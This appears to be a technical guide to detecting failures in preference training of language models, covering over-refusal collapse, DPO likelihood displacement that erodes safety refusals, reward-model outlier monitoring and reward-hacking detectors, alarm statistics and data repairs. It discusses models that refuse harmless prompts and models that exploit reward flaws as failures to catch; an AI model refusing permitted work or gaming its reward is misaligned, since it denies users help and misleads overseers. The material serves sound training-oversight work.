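Average reward, the main curve in reinforcement learning, rises during an abstention collapse if the reward model overvalues refusals. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't help much to detect the collapse if those pairs come from the same dataset, since they contain the same shortcuts.

KL divergence from the starting model can also mislead because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. A move from refusing 10% of the time to refusing everything, in the same words as before, adds only about 2.3, and a move to total abstention also adds little. A harmless change in tone that adds 0.05 per token adds 15 over a 300-token answer.

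### A near-perfect DPO run that changed nothing

DPO has no separate reward curve, so teams usually watch accuracy and margin. Accuracy is the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit score than the rejected one, and margin is the average difference between the two scores. Menezes and colleagues found that both can be high even when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

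The first of their three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO used pairs from an existing dataset. In the second, each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer that the model had actually given. They trained twice on these pairs with β = 0.1:

| Training | Accuracy | Chosen answer's implicit score | Margin | Held-out harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 56% | about 0 | 0.006 | Not reported |
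| 153 steps, higher learning rate | about 100% | +0.85 | 1.03 | 0 of 16 |

With only 16 prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as 19%, but the training had clearly failed. The model did no better on four of its own training prompts.

Even with these scores, the harmful answer can remain more probable than the refusal. At β = 0.1, an implicit score of +0.85 means that the typical chosen refusal became e^8.5, or about 4,900, times as probable. The rejected answer's score was 0.85 − 1.03 = −0.18, so it kept about a sixth of its probability. Together, these changes improved the refusal's odds against the harmful answer by a factor of about 30,000. But if the harmful answer was a million times as probable at the start, it is still 34 times as probable afterward. Accuracy is still 100%, because it measures only whether those odds improved.

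The gain may also come in the wrong part of the answer. A 30-token refusal might begin with a token that has a probability of only 0.1%. If training makes each of the other 29 tokens 1.34 times as probable, the whole refusal becomes about 4,900 times as probable, but the model still starts it only once in a thousand attempts. DPO calculates the margin by feeding the model two finished answers, so it scores every later token as if the model had already begun to refuse. When the model generates its own answer, the first few tokens largely determine the rest.

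Menezes and colleagues blame DPO's failure on the model's strong habit of complying and the small number of pairs. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because their third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from other developers and also failed to make the model safer. The supervised fine-tuning that replaced DPO trains the model to refuse from the first token, whether or not the refusal already beats some other answer.

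### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

In the Manacá run, the chosen answers became more probable. But DPO can also widen the margin while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as occurring when the loss falls but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up lower than before training.

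The lost probability has to go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but they can mean the opposite. Razin and colleagues trained three models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while "Yes" became much more likely. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, longer answers or conflicts between training examples, but this experiment shows it can happen without any of them.

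A simplified example shows how. Suppose a model represents each word by one number for how negative it is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". It multiplies this number by an internal value h and adds a constant to get the word's raw score. Training can raise "No" relative to "Never" by lowering h. If h falls by 2, the raw score of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 4:

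| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 24% |
| Never | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | 5% | 76% |

The model usually outputs "Yes", even though the preference pair looks better than before, with "No" now 63 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A team that watches only for over-refusal would miss this drop, so the plan includes harmful prompts.

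To find the responsible pairs, they use a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal representations across the tokens of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other too. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss that rewards the model for producing the chosen answer.

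This is in tension with the advice to match the two answers in length, layout and tone. Matching removes shortcuts but may also make the model's internal representations of the answers more similar. A refusal and a helpful answer still differ in meaning, so the greater risk probably comes from pairs that compare two refusals. A team can check its pairs for this problem by calculating their CHES scores before training.

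*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that in 2024 Pal and colleagues linked displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, and that several groups found that DPO harmed math and reasoning. Few answers to a math problem are correct, so any probability the chosen answer loses will mostly go to wrong ones.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, which changes the DPO loss to strengthen the pull toward the starting model whenever a chosen answer loses probability. Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes with ordinary DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. A team using ordinary DPO therefore has good reason to check the chosen answers' probabilities after one pass rather than wait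 for them to recover.

These remedies can lower win rates. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a length-corrected win rate of 9.4% for plain DPO, 4.3% for DPO with a supervised term, and 4.6% for Cal-DPO, which adjusts the implicit scores to keep the chosen answer's score from falling. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, because win rates don't measure safety. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the chosen answers' scores stayed steady with a supervised term, but the model still got worse at tasks outside its training. The other probes are therefore still needed when the chosen answers' scores are steady.

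The team should log the chosen and rejected scores separately, because the margin alone doesn't show which of them moved. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports a DPO run with a margin of about 27, from a chosen score of +2 and a rejected score of −25. *ACPO* calls this likelihood displacement because the chosen score had fallen from an earlier peak. But a score of +2 means the chosen answer was still more probable than at the start, so it doesn't count as displaced under Razin and colleagues' definition.

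### Detecting collapse inside the reward model

Probes catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for unusual answers in the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and its training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict the preference labels.

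They first compute these lists for answers from the starting model, and find their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new answer with representation s, they then calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures how far the answer lies from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. A difference of 2 adds 1 to d² in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 16 where it is 0.5. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. Miao and colleagues track the share of answers beyond that 1% threshold. When an ordinary reward model guided training, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. For Llama 2 7B, stopping at that point gave better win rates than finishing the run, with or without a KL penalty.

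To check the flags, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as bad if they were highly repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Across four models and 15 datasets, the bad answers lay much further from the starting model's answers than the normal ones. However, they show this only in plots, and don't report what share of bad answers the method catches or what share of good ones it flags. The 1% is only a theoretical rate for the starting model's answers. The real rate may be higher, because they discard that model's outliers before estimating the spread.

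The GPT-4 labels may contain errors too. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested newer models as detectors of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. Gemini and Qwen models wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of good answers, but GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. A judge with that error rate would flag about a third of the answers even in a healthy run.

For the failures in this plan, simple probes are a better main check than InfoRM's distance. They work with any training method, and a team can calculate their sampling error. The distance is useful only with InfoRM, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to bad answers. It could also miss a modest rise in over-refusal, because refusals of harmless prompts may resemble refusals the starting model already wrote. But it may reveal a failure nobody anticipated, so a team that already trains its policy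 with InfoRM could use it to pick answers for people to read.

Wang and colleagues describe an internal signal that takes less compute to measure, a sharp drop in the total size of the values in the policy's last layer. This drop is associated with a policy that has stopped using the prompt and relies on a template, as many trivial policies do. Probes are still needed to show whether the template is a refusal, padding or something else.

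### How many borderline prompts an alarm needs

Suppose the starting model refuses 5% of a large pool of borderline prompts, and the team wants to notice if this rises to 10%. It draws n prompts and sounds the alarm if the model refuses at least c of them. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm at one checkpoint is

a = Σ C(n,k)·0.05^k·0.95^(n−k), summed from k = c to n

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 and 0.95 with 0.90 gives the chance of detecting the rise. Over m independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)^m.

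| Borderline prompts | Alarm at | False alarm, one check | False alarm, 20 checks | Rise to 10% detected, one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5 refusals | 2.6% | 41% | 25% |
| 180 | 15 refusals | 3.7% | 53% | 81% |
| 360 | 31 refusals | 0.3% | 5% | 83% |

For a single check, 180 prompts are enough, but over 20 checks the same alarm would go off in about half of all healthy runs. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the checks, so a 5% risk for the whole run allows about 0.25% per check. Detecting a real rise just as reliably then takes about twice as many prompts. With 34 prompts, the number Menezes and colleagues used while developing their model, the alarm would usually miss the rise.

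The figures for 20 checks assume the checks are independent, but neighboring checkpoints answer the same prompts in similar ways. The real risk of a false alarm is therefore lower than 53% in the second case. In the third case, it is at most about 5%, however similar the checkpoints are.

A sensible alarm pauses the run rather than ending it. The team then tests the checkpoint on 360 reserve prompts. Because this is a single check, a threshold of 26 refusals is enough. With that threshold, the test confirms a real rise in the refusal rate to 10% about 97% of the time and mistakenly confirms a false alarm only 4% of the time.

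The 5% baseline should come from the same judge that scores the checkpoints, so that it includes the judge's usual errors. If the starting model refuses many more or fewer than 18 of the 360 prompts, the team should use McNemar's test to compare each checkpoint's refusals with the starting model's on each prompt, with the same correction for repeated checks.

### Tracing a symptom to the data

Once the team has confirmed an alarm, the pattern of results across the probe sets suggests where to look in the data. A high learning rate or a low β can cause some of the same symptoms, so the team should test the repaired data in a short run with unchanged settings before starting a full one.

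| Symptom | Likely flaw in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise on borderline prompts but not on ordinary ones | Alarming words predict that the refusal wins | Add matched prompts that share those words, with a rejected refusal for each harmless one |
| Refusals rise on every set | Refusals win most of the pairs they appear in | Bring the refusal win rate closer to half |
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall while the DPO margin grows | The two answers in many pairs are too similar | Remove pairs with high CHES scores |
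| Refusals of harmful prompts fall and the chosen answers stay probable | Too few harmful pairs | Add pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer |
| DPO accuracy nears 100% but the answers don't change | The model almost never writes anything like the chosen answers | Fine-tune on good answers first, then collect new pairs from that model |
| Answers grow longer but no more accurate | The longer answer wins even when it adds only filler | Add expansion pairs, balanced with truncation pairs |
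| Hedging rises on solvable questions | Hedged answers beat plain correct ones | Add pairs in which the plain correct answer wins |
| Coverage of solvable questions falls | "I don't know" wins too many pairs | Balance solvable and unsolvable questions, using the current model to sort them |
| The model answers unanswerable questions confidently | Abstention seldom or never wins | Add answerable and unanswerable versions of the same questions |
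| Unrelated answers begin the same way | A stock phrase appears mainly in chosen answers | Vary the openings, or use the same one in both answers |
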